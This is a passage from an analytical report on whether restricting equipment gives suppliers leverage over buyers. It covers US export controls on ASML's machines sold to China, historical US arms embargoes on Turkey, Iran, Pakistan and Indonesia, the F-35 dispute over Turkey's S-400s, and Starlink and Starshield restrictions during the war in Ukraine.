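ASML has a large financial interest in the outcome. China accounted for 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by a tenth.

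ASML's arguments about servicing have also varied with what suited the company at the time. When it denied in June 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, it stressed how much servicing the machines need. Five months later, its chief executive told an American audience that other mechanics would immediately take over the servicing of DUV machines. The two statements are compatible because EUV machines are far more delicate.

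In an interview two years earlier, Fouquet said that the ban on EUV sales was effective and would leave Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). His view on servicing is a little more credible because he does not claim that export controls never work. Unlike a sales ban, which keeps machines out of China, a servicing ban leaves hundreds of them there.

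### An orphaned fleet

*Lithography War* estimates that about 350 immersion machines, together worth more than $25 billion, are at work in China. The engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein argues that if ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker called Shanghai Aishengna could service them and copy them part by part.

The engineer thinks the data from the machines would be worth even more than the parts. Immersion machines constantly record their performance, and ASML uses these records, which its customers cannot see, to improve the next model. A Chinese company with access to the records could learn how ASML develops its machines, and perhaps build a model that Washington has banned.

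On this view, the best way to hold back Chinese toolmakers is to keep selling China some immersion machines. A chipmaker that can buy a proven machine has little reason to risk its production on a new one, and a toolmaker that cannot get its machines into a busy factory does not learn how to improve them. The engineer cites Nikon, which by this account builds immersion machines as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced factories.

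Chinese engineers already have access to ASML's machines, and some may have studied them closely. But a factory that takes one apart today risks losing the company's help with all the others. The threat of losing service can restrain a customer for years, but once ASML has left for good, the factory has much less to lose by dismantling a machine.

The claim about design data is harder to assess. If ASML's customers cannot read the records, ASML must protect them somehow, and its departure would not by itself remove the protection. Chinese engineers might break it in time, or collect new data with their own instruments. They would still have to make the lenses, and knowing how well a lens should perform would not enable them to polish one. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983.

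The engineer's interests are also hard to judge, because the pseudonym hides any employer or shareholding. *Lithography War* openly favours keeping Western control of lithography and promises an alternative plan for limiting Chinese production. A career in the industry is a good reason to take the technical account seriously, but readers cannot verify that career. ASML makes a milder version of the argument. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the Act would speed up the development of competing technology in China. Reuters reported his remarks, and the state-owned Global Times repeated them in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

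ChinaTalk is skeptical that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own chipmaking machines, because China was trying to do so long before the Act and existing controls already give it strong reason to continue. The Act might still affect which tools Chinese chipmakers use, since they have often preferred foreign ones. If ASML could no longer service their machines, some would have to try Aishengna.

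### Stockpiles and substitutes

Chinese companies have been preparing for tighter controls for years. The trade group SEMI calculated that China probably spent more on chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2024 than Taiwan, South Korea and the United States combined, according to EDB's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*. It attributed the spending to stockpiling before expected restrictions. China's smaller share of ASML's sales in 2026 does not necessarily mean the buying has ended, because demand for AI chips has also increased ASML's sales elsewhere.

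The MATCH Act could set off another round of stockpiling. Its deadline would give Chinese buyers at least 150 days to order whatever they could, and up to 240 if officials used the waiver. To use it, officials would have to acknowledge that risk and tell Congress what they had done to prevent it.

There are no reliable public figures for how many spare parts Chinese factories hold. Stockpiles work best for parts that wear out at a predictable rate, because a factory can work out how many it will need. They help much less when a part that rarely fails breaks. A chipmaker that has bought more machines than it needs has some protection against such failures, because it can take the part from an idle machine.

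Aishengna has built China's first domestic immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware. It built them in response to existing controls as much as threatened ones, but they do not yet end China's dependence on foreign suppliers. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls lithography China's "most stubborn bottleneck" in chipmaking equipment. Some forecasters expect China to be able to make the more advanced immersion machines by 2030, but *Lithography War*, written by an engineer, calls that far too optimistic. Even if the forecasters are right, Chinese factories facing a servicing ban in 2027 would have to keep their ASML machines running on their own for about three years before they could start replacing them.

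## Did earlier arms cut-offs change what buyers did?

The buyer quickly did what Washington wanted in only one of five well-known American cut-offs since 1975, and in that case money probably mattered more than weapons. All five cut-offs hurt the buyer's forces or kept them from growing, but the buyers whose equipment was most affected were not the most likely to comply.

The MATCH Act would cut off Chinese factories without giving Beijing any way to end the cut-off. The five arms cases are a better test of leverage because each came with a demand that the buyer could, in principle, have met.

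### Turkey, 1975 to 1978

Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 after a coup there backed by the military government in Athens, and by August its troops held more than a third of the island. The troops had used American weapons, which the terms of supply reserved mainly for self-defence. Congress stopped arms sales and military aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975, over President Ford's objections. It wanted substantial progress towards an agreement on the Turkish troops in Cyprus.

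The State Department's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum*, an assessment by American intelligence agencies, predicted that Turkey would feel the loss of spare parts at once. Nearly 30 per cent of the grant aid Turkey had yet to receive was for parts, overhaul and repair. A three-week interruption in December had already forced the Turks to reschedule maintenance and strip some equipment for parts. The memorandum described them as unusually good at keeping old equipment going, but it considered this a stopgap and predicted that readiness would fall faster in some services than in others.

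Turkey did not withdraw from Cyprus. Eight days after the embargo began, Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state within a future federation. In July Turkey suspended American operations at bases used to monitor the Soviet Union. It also had reason to ask for more money if the bases reopened. TIME's *Eyeless in Ankara* reported that Turkey got $40 million a year in aid under its bases agreement, while Spain got ten times as much for half a dozen bases.

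Congress eased the arms embargo on Turkey in October 1975. In 1978 President Carter pressed Congress to lift the remaining restrictions, although there had been no progress on Cyprus. According to the State Department's documentary history of the period, many American officials had concluded that the embargo was seriously weakening Turkey's defences and NATO's. Congress agreed to lift the restrictions that year, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus.

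The embargo clearly degraded Turkey's equipment, but it was a poor test of whether withholding arms can change a buyer's policy. Two U.S. presidents opposed it, so Ankara could reasonably expect Congress to relent. Cyprus was also a national cause that no Turkish government could easily abandon. Durmaz's *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978* (2014) studies a more lasting effect, the growth of Turkey's own arms industry.

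### Iran after 1979

Iran ordered 80 F-14s in the 1970s, and 79 arrived before the shah fell in early 1979. No other foreign air force flew the jet. Some American parts kept coming after the revolution, until Iranian students seized the US embassy that November. President Carter then stopped all military shipments and demanded the release of the hostages. In a debate in October 1980, he said Iran would get the equipment it had already paid for once the hostages were safe.

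Iraq had invaded a month earlier, so Iran lost its aircraft supplier just when it needed the aircraft. Some Western estimates in the mid-1980s put the number of airworthy F-14s below 20, yet Iran reportedly flew 25 over Tehran in February 1985. Its mechanics stripped some jets to repair others, its factories copied parts, and its agents bought more parts on the black market. A few F-14s survived into the 2020s. In June 2025 Israel released footage of its air force bombing two of them on the ground.

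The fleet shrank a good deal, partly for lack of parts and partly because the new government had purged pilots and technicians whom it suspected of loyalty to the shah.

Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, after 444 days. The agreement released billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets but did not include weapons, so the money was probably a stronger inducement than weapons. The war with Iraq also gave Iran a reason to settle with the United States.

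Four years later, the Reagan administration used Iran's need for arms as a bargaining tool. It secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for Hawk air-defence missiles, hoping that Tehran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Militants freed three hostages but kidnapped three more. Since then, no American government has seriously offered to resume supporting Iran's aircraft, so Iran has had no prospect of regaining that support by changing its policies.

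### Pakistan after 1990

The Pressler Amendment, a 1985 American law, allowed military aid and sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. President Reagan did so while Pakistan was helping to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President Bush certified Pakistan again that October but declined to a year later.

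Pakistan's existing fleet of about 40 F-16s kept flying through the 1990s, though a shortage of parts limited how much. The greater loss was 28 new F-16s, which went into storage in Arizona while Pakistan was still paying for them. In 1998 the United States agreed to compensate Pakistan, partly in wheat.

Pakistan reportedly stopped producing weapons-grade uranium in the early 1990s, which may have been a partial concession, but it kept its nuclear programme. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Clinton administration offered to release F-16s if Pakistan did not test its own. Pakistan went ahead with its tests about two weeks later.

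Pakistan bought more from China whenever American supplies stopped, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), which examines what Pakistan and Turkey did after American suspensions. Chinese weapons were much less advanced at the time and could not fully replace American ones. Pakistan valued its F-16s for their performance and as a mark of national standing, and the study says it made notable but narrow concessions to keep them supplied. Washington may therefore have had some leverage over smaller matters.

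The Stimson Center lists a serious military threat among the conditions that make a buyer more dependent on its supplier. The same threat can also make a buyer less willing to give in, as it did in Pakistan. Pakistan wanted both F-16s and nuclear weapons because of India, and it could not get the jets without giving up what it saw as its best protection. The timing of the cut-off didn't help, because to many Pakistanis it looked as if Washington had acted on its principles only once it no longer needed their help in Afghanistan. Washington needed Pakistan again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it later resumed F-16 sales even though Pakistan by then openly had nuclear weapons.

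### Indonesia from 1999

In August 1999 the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and drove most of the population from their homes. The United States wanted Indonesia to stop the violence and admit foreign peacekeepers. On 9 September President Clinton suspended military ties with Indonesia, and he soon stopped arms sales. Indonesia's President Habibie agreed to admit peacekeepers on 12 September.

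The loss of American weapons may have added to the pressure on Indonesia, but it is unlikely to have decided the matter, since three days is too short for aircraft to wear out. Indonesia was also recovering from the Asian financial crisis with the help of loans, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had made it clear that the money was at risk. Habibie had also offered East Timor the vote himself, against the wishes of many officers.

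Congress kept restrictions in place and added demands, above all for trials of the officers responsible. This time Indonesia struggled to keep its F-16s flying, and many of its C-130 transport aircraft could not fly when a tsunami devastated Aceh in December 2004. But Indonesia's special court convicted only six of the 18 people it tried, and higher courts overturned every conviction. In 2003 the government bought four Sukhoi fighters from Russia.

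Washington lifted the main restrictions in November 2005, largely because it wanted Indonesian help against terrorism. Indonesia had met the first demand before the cut-off did any damage, and it never really met the second despite the years of damage that followed.

### Turkey and the F-35 since 2019

In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about $2.5 billion. American officials feared that Moscow could use a Turkish S-400 to learn about the F-35, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). They told Turkey to choose between the two. When the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. In December 2020 it added sanctions under CAATSA, a law that penalises large deals with Russia's arms industry.

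Turkey lost access to the 100 F-35s it had planned to buy, and had none at home that could be degraded. Its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, says it had already invested $1.4 billion. Six of the jets are still in storage in the United States, where Turkish pilots had trained on them. The cut-off also hurt the supplier, because Turkish companies made hundreds of F-35 parts and the Pentagon had to find other factories to make them.

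Turkey kept the S-400 but did not break fully with the United States. The Stimson Center found that by 2023 Turkey had refrained from activating the system for fear of further sanctions and was asking Washington for F-16s. Turkey threatened to buy Russian Su-35 fighters instead, but many observers considered this a bargaining tactic, since Turkey was the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and had built its maintenance around the aircraft. In January 2024, Washington approved a large F-16 sale, days after Turkey ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. The sale probably gave Washington some leverage over Turkey's decision on Sweden, but not over the S-400.

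#### The talks of 2026

President Trump revived the subject of F-35 sales to Turkey before NATO's July summit in Ankara. Al-Monitor's *Trump hints at F-35 breakthrough with Turkey ahead of NATO summit* (2026) reported that his administration was also moving ahead with jet engine sales despite the sanctions. But a 2019 law bars F-35 sales to Turkey while it keeps its S-400s, and bars Turkey from rejoining the programme while it owns or operates them. The State Department wrote in a July letter that Turkey did not meet the legal requirements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State Dept. letter, Turkey does not meet legal requirements to receive F-35*.

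Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, restated the position in an October interview with the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. He said Turkey had already paid for some aircraft and Trump wanted to deliver them, but "until those conditions are met, the sale cannot go ahead" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Rubio says Trump wants F-35 deliveries to Türkiye*). Manuel (2026) reports in *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer* that a Turkish deputy defence minister, Alpaslan Kavaklıoğlu, had confirmed negotiations over the six stored jets and the sanctions, and expected a solution soon.

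On 1 December Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and would get the F-35s (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Turkey did not confirm this. Two days later, its defence ministry said only that contacts would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*).

Turkey needs to find another country to take its S-400s. Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Turkey had been discussing a transfer to the United Arab Emirates since July. Arms contracts commonly forbid resale without the supplier's consent, so Turkey might need Russia's permission to satisfy the United States. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said Trump could decide on the F-35s once another country had the S-400s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says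 US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. His Turkish counterpart still wanted all 100 jets on the original terms. Members of both parties in Congress had misgivings, and Congress can block a major arms sale.

If Turkey gives up the S-400s, this will be the strongest evidence in the five cases that withholding weapons can change a buyer's policy. But the change will have taken more than seven years, and Washington will have traded jets, and probably an end to sanctions, to get it. Trump and Erdoğan also get on well, and Turkey loses little by giving up S-400s it has hardly used.

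### Did more damage bring more compliance?

| Cut-off | Length | Effect on equipment | Main demand | Did the buyer meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, over Cyprus | 1975–78, eased after eight months | Shortages within weeks; serious harm by 1978 | Progress on Turkish troops in Cyprus | No |
| Iran | Since 1979 | Fleet shrank, but some F-14s lasted over 40 years | Release of embassy hostages | After 14 months, in a deal without weapons |
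| Pakistan | From 1990 until after September 2001 | 28 new jets withheld; older ones flew less | No nuclear device | No, apart from a reported pause in uranium production |
| Indonesia | 1999–2005 | None at first; many aircraft grounded later | Peacekeepers, then trials of officers | Peacekeepers within days; no lasting convictions |
| Turkey, over the S-400 | Since 2019 | New jets withheld | Removal of the S-400s | Not by early December 2026, though Trump says it has agreed |

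Equipment that buyers already had in service deteriorated in every case, but more slowly than a count of missing parts would suggest, because mechanics took parts from grounded aircraft and other suppliers filled some of the gaps. Iran's F-14s are the extreme example. They are an imperfect guide to the F-35, which depends far more on American software and data, but they give good reason to distrust predictions that a whole fleet will soon be useless.

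The condition of buyers' equipment did not determine whether they changed policy. Iran's air force suffered for decades without any lasting change in Iranian policy, while Indonesia gave way before it ran out of any parts. Turkey may now give up its S-400s to obtain jets that have never been based in Turkey. Buyers seem to have responded more to what they could still gain than to what they had lost, and to have resisted hardest when the supplier demanded something they considered vital. Five famous disputes can't establish this as a rule, especially since money, war and personal relations between leaders changed at the same time.

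Cut-offs also test only a supplier's bargaining power. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, separates this from structural and hegemonic power, the less direct ways in which supplying arms can shape a client's options and outlook. Turkey is an example of structural power. Whenever American supplies fell, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO countries because its forces used NATO equipment and methods, according to the Stimson Center. The United States could not get Turkish troops out of Cyprus, but decades of American supply had made it expensive for Turkey to buy outside NATO.

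### What larger studies found

John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) covers a much larger set of cases, 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to make a recipient comply with American wishes. Sislin used logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of one of two outcomes, to test 16 possible reasons why attempts succeeded or failed.

The United States was more likely to succeed when it promised or gave something than when it threatened or punished. It was also more likely to succeed when it wanted to change the recipient's foreign policy, when civilians governed the recipient, and when the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms. Attempts in the first half of the Cold War did better than later ones, which Sislin connects with America's greater power at the time.

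The result for America's share of a recipient's arms is the best statistical evidence here that dependence creates leverage, but dependence does not guarantee success. Turkey in 1975 had a civilian government, relied heavily on American arms and faced a demand about foreign policy, yet it refused. However, it faced a punishment, which according to Sislin tends to work less well than a reward. The data end before the Indonesian and S-400 disputes, and many buyers today have more suppliers to choose from than they did in 1960.

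A later study reached a gloomier conclusion about military aid. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, measured cooperation with events data, which record how governments act towards each other, and allowed for countries that shared American preferences anyway. Sullivan, in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, gives the period as 1990 to 2004 and describes three rival theories:

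- Under "arms for influence", more aid brings more cooperation.
- Under "lonely superpower", governments that take a lot of aid defy Washington so as not to look like its puppets.
- Under "reverse leverage", Washington gives most to the countries it needs most, and those countries can therefore afford to ignore it.

Aid may affect cooperation, and cooperation also affects aid, so the researchers used simultaneous equations to estimate both effects together. They also followed countries over time and used Heckman models to account for how Washington chose which countries received any aid.

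With limited exceptions, more American military aid led to less cooperation with the United States. One exception was Georgia, which sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after a large increase in aid. Countries that got aid also cooperated less than countries that got none, a pattern that Sullivan finds largely consistent with reverse leverage. Washington tended to cut aid after a country became more cooperative and to raise it after a country became less so.

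These findings weaken the idea that military aid generally wins goodwill, but they are weaker evidence about cut-offs. A country may quarrel with Washington more often and still give way when refusing a demand would threaten its supply of engine parts. The study measures aid, not dependence, so it would count a rich buyer that pays for its own F-35s as receiving nothing. And if Washington hardly ever made aid conditional on behaviour, the data can't show how recipients would have responded to conditions. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) argues that conditional military aid tends to be the most effective way to influence partners, but that Washington mostly relies on persuasion.

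More recent research examines how buyers pressure suppliers. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, used American archives to study Taiwan in the 1970s, when Washington wanted to reduce arms sales in order to improve relations with Beijing. Taiwan's leaders complained that the United States was abandoning a loyal friend and that other American allies were watching. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980. Pakistan had earlier made similar complaints with little success, which Spindel attributes to its overtures to China.

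The archives support her account. They record Henry Kissinger saying that Washington did not need Taiwan but worried about how other countries would react to a sudden reversal. But Taiwan also had many supporters in Congress, who would probably have defended some arms sales even if other allies' reactions had not been a concern.

### The threats that leave no embargo to count

All this evidence omits buyers that quietly dropped a plan before a supplier imposed an embargo, and these may be the cases where suppliers were most successful. Studies of actual cut-offs mainly cover buyers that were willing to endure one.

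An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 100 governments consider a policy that their supplier opposes, and 60 drop it because they fear a cut-off. The supplier privately warns the other 40, and 20 of them back down. It cuts off the remaining 20, and four of those eventually comply. A study of the embargoes would find a 20 per cent success rate, although the fear or experience of a cut-off changed the policies of 84 of the 100 governments.

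Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, examined the same kind of problem in military crises. A government that challenges a country with obviously strong interests at stake has done so despite knowing about them, so it is likely to be unusually determined. Strong interests can therefore seem to have no deterrent effect in the crises that occur, even if they prevented many others. Similarly, Turkey knew in 2019 that it might lose the F-35 and still took delivery of the S-400. Buyers who cared less about Russian missiles, or more about the F-35, may never have reached the point of delivery.

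In South Korea, American pressure succeeded without an arms embargo, so a list of embargoes would miss the case. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. American officials warned Seoul that the whole security relationship was at risk, and it cancelled the purchase in 1976. This was not a pure test of arms supply, because much more than weapons was at stake, including American troops in South Korea.

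Private threats that succeed are hard to count, which makes them a convenient excuse for a theory that keeps failing in public cases. Some private threats must have failed too. A supplier may hint at a cut-off, be refused and do nothing, so a failed threat can also leave no embargo. Or it may make no threat because it needs the buyer's bases or fears sending the buyer to a rival. The visible record probably understates suppliers' leverage, but nobody can say by how much without records of private threats and the plans that buyers abandoned.

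The visible cases are also unusual because in four of the five, Congress wrote the restrictions into law, sometimes against the president's wishes. This can make a threat more credible, as Rubio's answer to Turkey shows, because the buyer cannot get the demand dropped just by winning over the president. But it also makes the reward for complying less certain. Turkey could send its S-400s abroad, as Trump has asked, and Congress could still block the jets.

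## What happened when suppliers limited equipment during the war in Ukraine?

Restrictions on equipment in use in Ukraine usually took effect within hours or days, much faster than the arms embargoes of earlier decades, but they did not reliably change policy. Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal eight days after Washington suspended military aid in March 2025. SpaceX later cut off terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, and Russian units struggled to communicate. Ukraine's own satellite terminals then slowed down in October 2026, but there is no public sign that Kyiv gave anything up.

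Congress imposed none of these restrictions. President Trump ordered the 2025 pause openly, and SpaceX chief Elon Musk publicly confirmed the action against Russian users. Nobody has accepted responsibility for the speed limit on Ukraine's terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

### The pause of March 2025

On 28 February 2025 Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, quarrelled with Trump and Vice President JD Vance in front of the cameras at the White House. He left without signing a planned agreement on Ukrainian minerals. Three days later Trump suspended American military aid, including weapons already on their way. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. By 7 March Washington had blocked Ukrainian users from a government service that provides commercial satellite images. Maxar, which took many of the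 images, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency confirmed this.

The halt in deliveries was too short to empty Ukraine's ammunition stores. The loss of intelligence had a faster effect, especially on strikes with HIMARS, a truck-mounted American launcher whose guided rockets fly to coordinates that the crew enters. The launcher can use coordinates from any source, but The Washington Post had reported in 2023 that American personnel supplied or checked them for most HIMARS strikes. During the pause, Ukrainian officials and soldiers told journalists that the American data had stopped coming. Ukraine could still find targets near the front with its own drones, but had more trouble locating those further back.

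Accounts differ on how much intelligence Washington withheld. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said on 10 March that the United States had never cut off information Ukraine needed for its defence. Some Ukrainian accounts described a broader halt.

The evidence about Ukraine's F-16s is weaker. The jets carry jamming pods that need up-to-date information on Russian radars, much as an F-35 needs its mission data file. In 2024 an American electronic warfare squadron reprogrammed this equipment for Ukraine with Danish and Norwegian help. Forbes reported in March 2025 that the American updates had stopped, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. Even if the report was right, the pods would have kept working with their last update, and Russia had only a few days to exploit the gap. There is no evidence for the rumour that Washington had switched off the jets themselves, and Ukraine's air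 force said that F-16s helped to repel a Russian missile attack on 7 March.

Russia made its largest gains of those days in its own Kursk region, where Ukraine had held territory since the previous summer. Russian troops had retaken Sudzha, the main town there, by 13 March. TIME quoted an unnamed officer who blamed the pause for hundreds of Ukrainian deaths. The pause may well have increased Ukraine's losses during the retreat, but Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months, and Russian drones were already attacking the only good supply road to its troops there.

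Washington wanted Zelenskyy to commit to peace talks. Keith Kellogg, another of Trump's envoys, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. On 4 March Zelenskyy called the White House quarrel regrettable, said he was ready to work under Trump's leadership and proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia would do the same. A week later, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a full 30-day ceasefire, provided Russia did too. The United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing the same day.

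This was a real concession, because Ukraine had previously wanted any ceasefire to come with security guarantees and the Jeddah statement contained none. Ukraine gave up little in practice, however, because it would have had to stop fighting only if Russia did, and Russia never agreed to the full ceasefire. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, but it had been ready to sign one before the quarrel.

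The pause still produced a faster result than any of the older American embargoes, except perhaps the one on Indonesia. Zelenskyy knew what Washington had stopped and could meet its demand with a single statement. Once he did, Washington lifted the pause within hours. Turkey had no comparably easy way to satisfy Congress over Cyprus in 1975. The loss of intelligence probably put more pressure on Kyiv than the delayed weapons did, because it affected the fighting at once. But Zelenskyy also had reason to fear losing American support altogether, which may have mattered more than either.

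Other governments drew their own conclusions, and within days Europeans were arguing about whether Washington could switch off the F-35.

### Russia's Starlink terminals

SpaceX does not sell Starlink, its commercial satellite internet service, in Russia, but Russian forces bought terminals through other countries and came to rely on them at the front. In January 2026, Ukrainian officials reported that Russia was also mounting terminals on attack drones. A drone with a satellite link is hard to jam, and its operator can steer it from far away until it hits.

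SpaceX responded to a Ukrainian request in two steps. Around the end of January, according to Ukrainian reports, it began to cut off terminals moving faster than about 75 km/h. On 1 February Musk wrote that the measures against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked. The limit made terminals useless on fast drones but did not affect those in trenches and command posts. It also caused problems for some Ukrainian users.

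The Ukrainian government then drew up a list of approved terminals. Civilians registered theirs at public service centres or online, while military units used a separate channel. Ukraine passed the list to SpaceX, and in early February unlisted terminals in the country stopped working.

The list of registered terminals was a form of remote disablement, and it was much more precise than the speed limit, which was remote throttling. Russian and Ukrainian positions are often only a few hundred metres apart, so SpaceX could hardly have distinguished the two sides by location alone, but it could check whether a particular terminal was registered.

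Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist who was advising the defence ministry, said the cut-off had been a catastrophe for Russian command and had halted assaults in many places. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Russian military bloggers, who had little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, also complained about the outages.

The news agency AFP calculated that Ukraine regained about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February, its fastest advance since 2023. AFP used data from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, which thought the Ukrainian counter-attacks probably took advantage of the Starlink cut-off. At about the same time, the Russian government was also restricting Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers used. The Starlink cut-off therefore probably helped Ukraine, but it can't be credited with the whole advance.

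Russian forces tried to get around the list. Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were paying people in Ukraine to register terminals for them and pressing the families of prisoners of war to do the same. Russian units could also use radio links and cables, which are slower to install and easier to lose under fire.

The episode shows how quickly an army can suffer when it loses a service its operations depend on, but it is not evidence of leverage over a buyer. The Russian users had no contract with SpaceX, and nobody offered to reconnect them in return for a change in Russian policy. The episode also showed that SpaceX could impose a speed limit across a war zone within days. It did so in February at Kyiv's request, but eight months later a similar limit grounded Ukrainian drones.

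### The Starshield speed cap

Ukrainian forces use ordinary Starlink mainly for communications and data, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Drone pilots use Starshield to guide interceptors and strike targets up to about 200 km from the front. Starshield relies on the same satellites as Starlink, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer.

During the night before 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved. According to The Insider, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine's forces had received no warning and that the restriction had disrupted a number of missions. Stanciuc collected reports of terminals dropping out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One Ukrainian corps said its pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h. By 15 October terminals were working in motion at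 up to 160 km/h, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Banco and Slattery of Reuters. This cap was an improvement for units whose terminals had at first dropped out at lower speeds.

The clearest effect was on interceptors. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 160 km/h would fall four kilometres further behind every minute. It could not catch even the older propeller-driven Shahed, which cruises at about 180 km/h. The interceptor's operator might still hit a drone flying towards it, but would probably get only one chance.

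A slower strike drone is harder to launch and easier for Russian air defences to hit. Some Ukrainian units send drones in groups in which only one carries a satellite terminal and relays the signal to the rest, so that they can reach targets behind Russian jammers. If the terminal loses its connection, the other drones lose the signal too. An officer who commanded such strikes told Politico that all operations were on hold and compared the speed cap to a nuclear strike.

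That was an exaggeration, at least for the armed forces as a whole. According to a 23 October headline listed in h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026), Ukraine hit Russian targets despite the disruption. No public figures appear to exist for how many Russian drones got through because of the cap, or how many Ukrainian missions it stopped.

### Who ordered the cap?

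Banco and Slattery cite two US officials and a Western official who said the order came from inside the White House. Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to slow down. The officials did not say who made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said that when Kyiv called Washington for an explanation, it was told the decision came from the White House.

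Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gave a different account. People familiar with the matter told CBS that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions. Musk had already written on X that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president.

The administration did little to clear this up. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" and said it did not control SpaceX, according to an Axios report summarised in h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes "a blame game of sorts" among officials and their allies. The Associated Press'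 *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged in late October that SpaceX had throttled Starlink in Ukraine. He said this was because the country had broken the company's terms of service, which Ukrainian officials denied. Musk still maintained that the US government was responsible for any change to Starshield.

| Who | Who ordered the Starshield limit? | Why? |
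|---|---|---|
| Officials cited by Banco and Slattery | Someone in the White House, through the Pentagon | Not stated |
| A senior US official, 15 October | Not the president | Not stated |
| The White House, as reported by Axios | Nobody | A technical malfunction |
| Trump | Not him; in November he said he did not know who had | Not stated |
| JD Vance | Hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk | Not stated |
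| Musk | The US military or the president | For ordinary Starlink only, a "loophole" that allowed lethal use |
| People cited by CBS News | Musk | Not stated |
| A source cited by The Telegraph | Trump and Musk were "both in it" | Not stated |
| SpaceX, as reported by Zelenskyy in November | Nobody; it denied that any restriction was in place | A technical issue |
| Zelenskyy | He called the cap planned and political | Political will |

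A technical fault is the least convincing explanation. The limit settled at 100 miles an hour, and a round number in the units an American company would use suggests that it was chosen deliberately. Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had sent vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, where the terminals worked normally at speed. According to a letter from nine US senators, SpaceX had reportedly acknowledged a restriction at 100 miles an hour. A fault could explain the uneven failures of the first night, but a hurried change that went wrong could explain them equally well.

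It is harder to tell whether the restriction came from the White House or Musk. The Reuters account has sources in more than one government, and what Kyiv heard from Washington supports it. The official denial covered only a request by the president personally, so it does not contradict that account. But CBS's account may also be true. Musk could have agreed to a White House request, or proposed the restriction himself and got the White House to pass it to the Pentagon. The source who told The Telegraph that both men were involved described something similar.

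The way Starshield is run also leaves it unclear who was responsible for the limit. The senators understood that the US Space Force manages contracts for at least some of the service, so the Pentagon could ask for a limit as a customer. SpaceX runs the satellites, so it could probably impose one without asking. Another possibility, based on Musk's story about a loophole, is that a change meant for ordinary Starlink terminals also affected Starshield terminals on the same network. That could explain the first night of the cap, but not why it lasted ten days while the Ukrainian government publicly protested.

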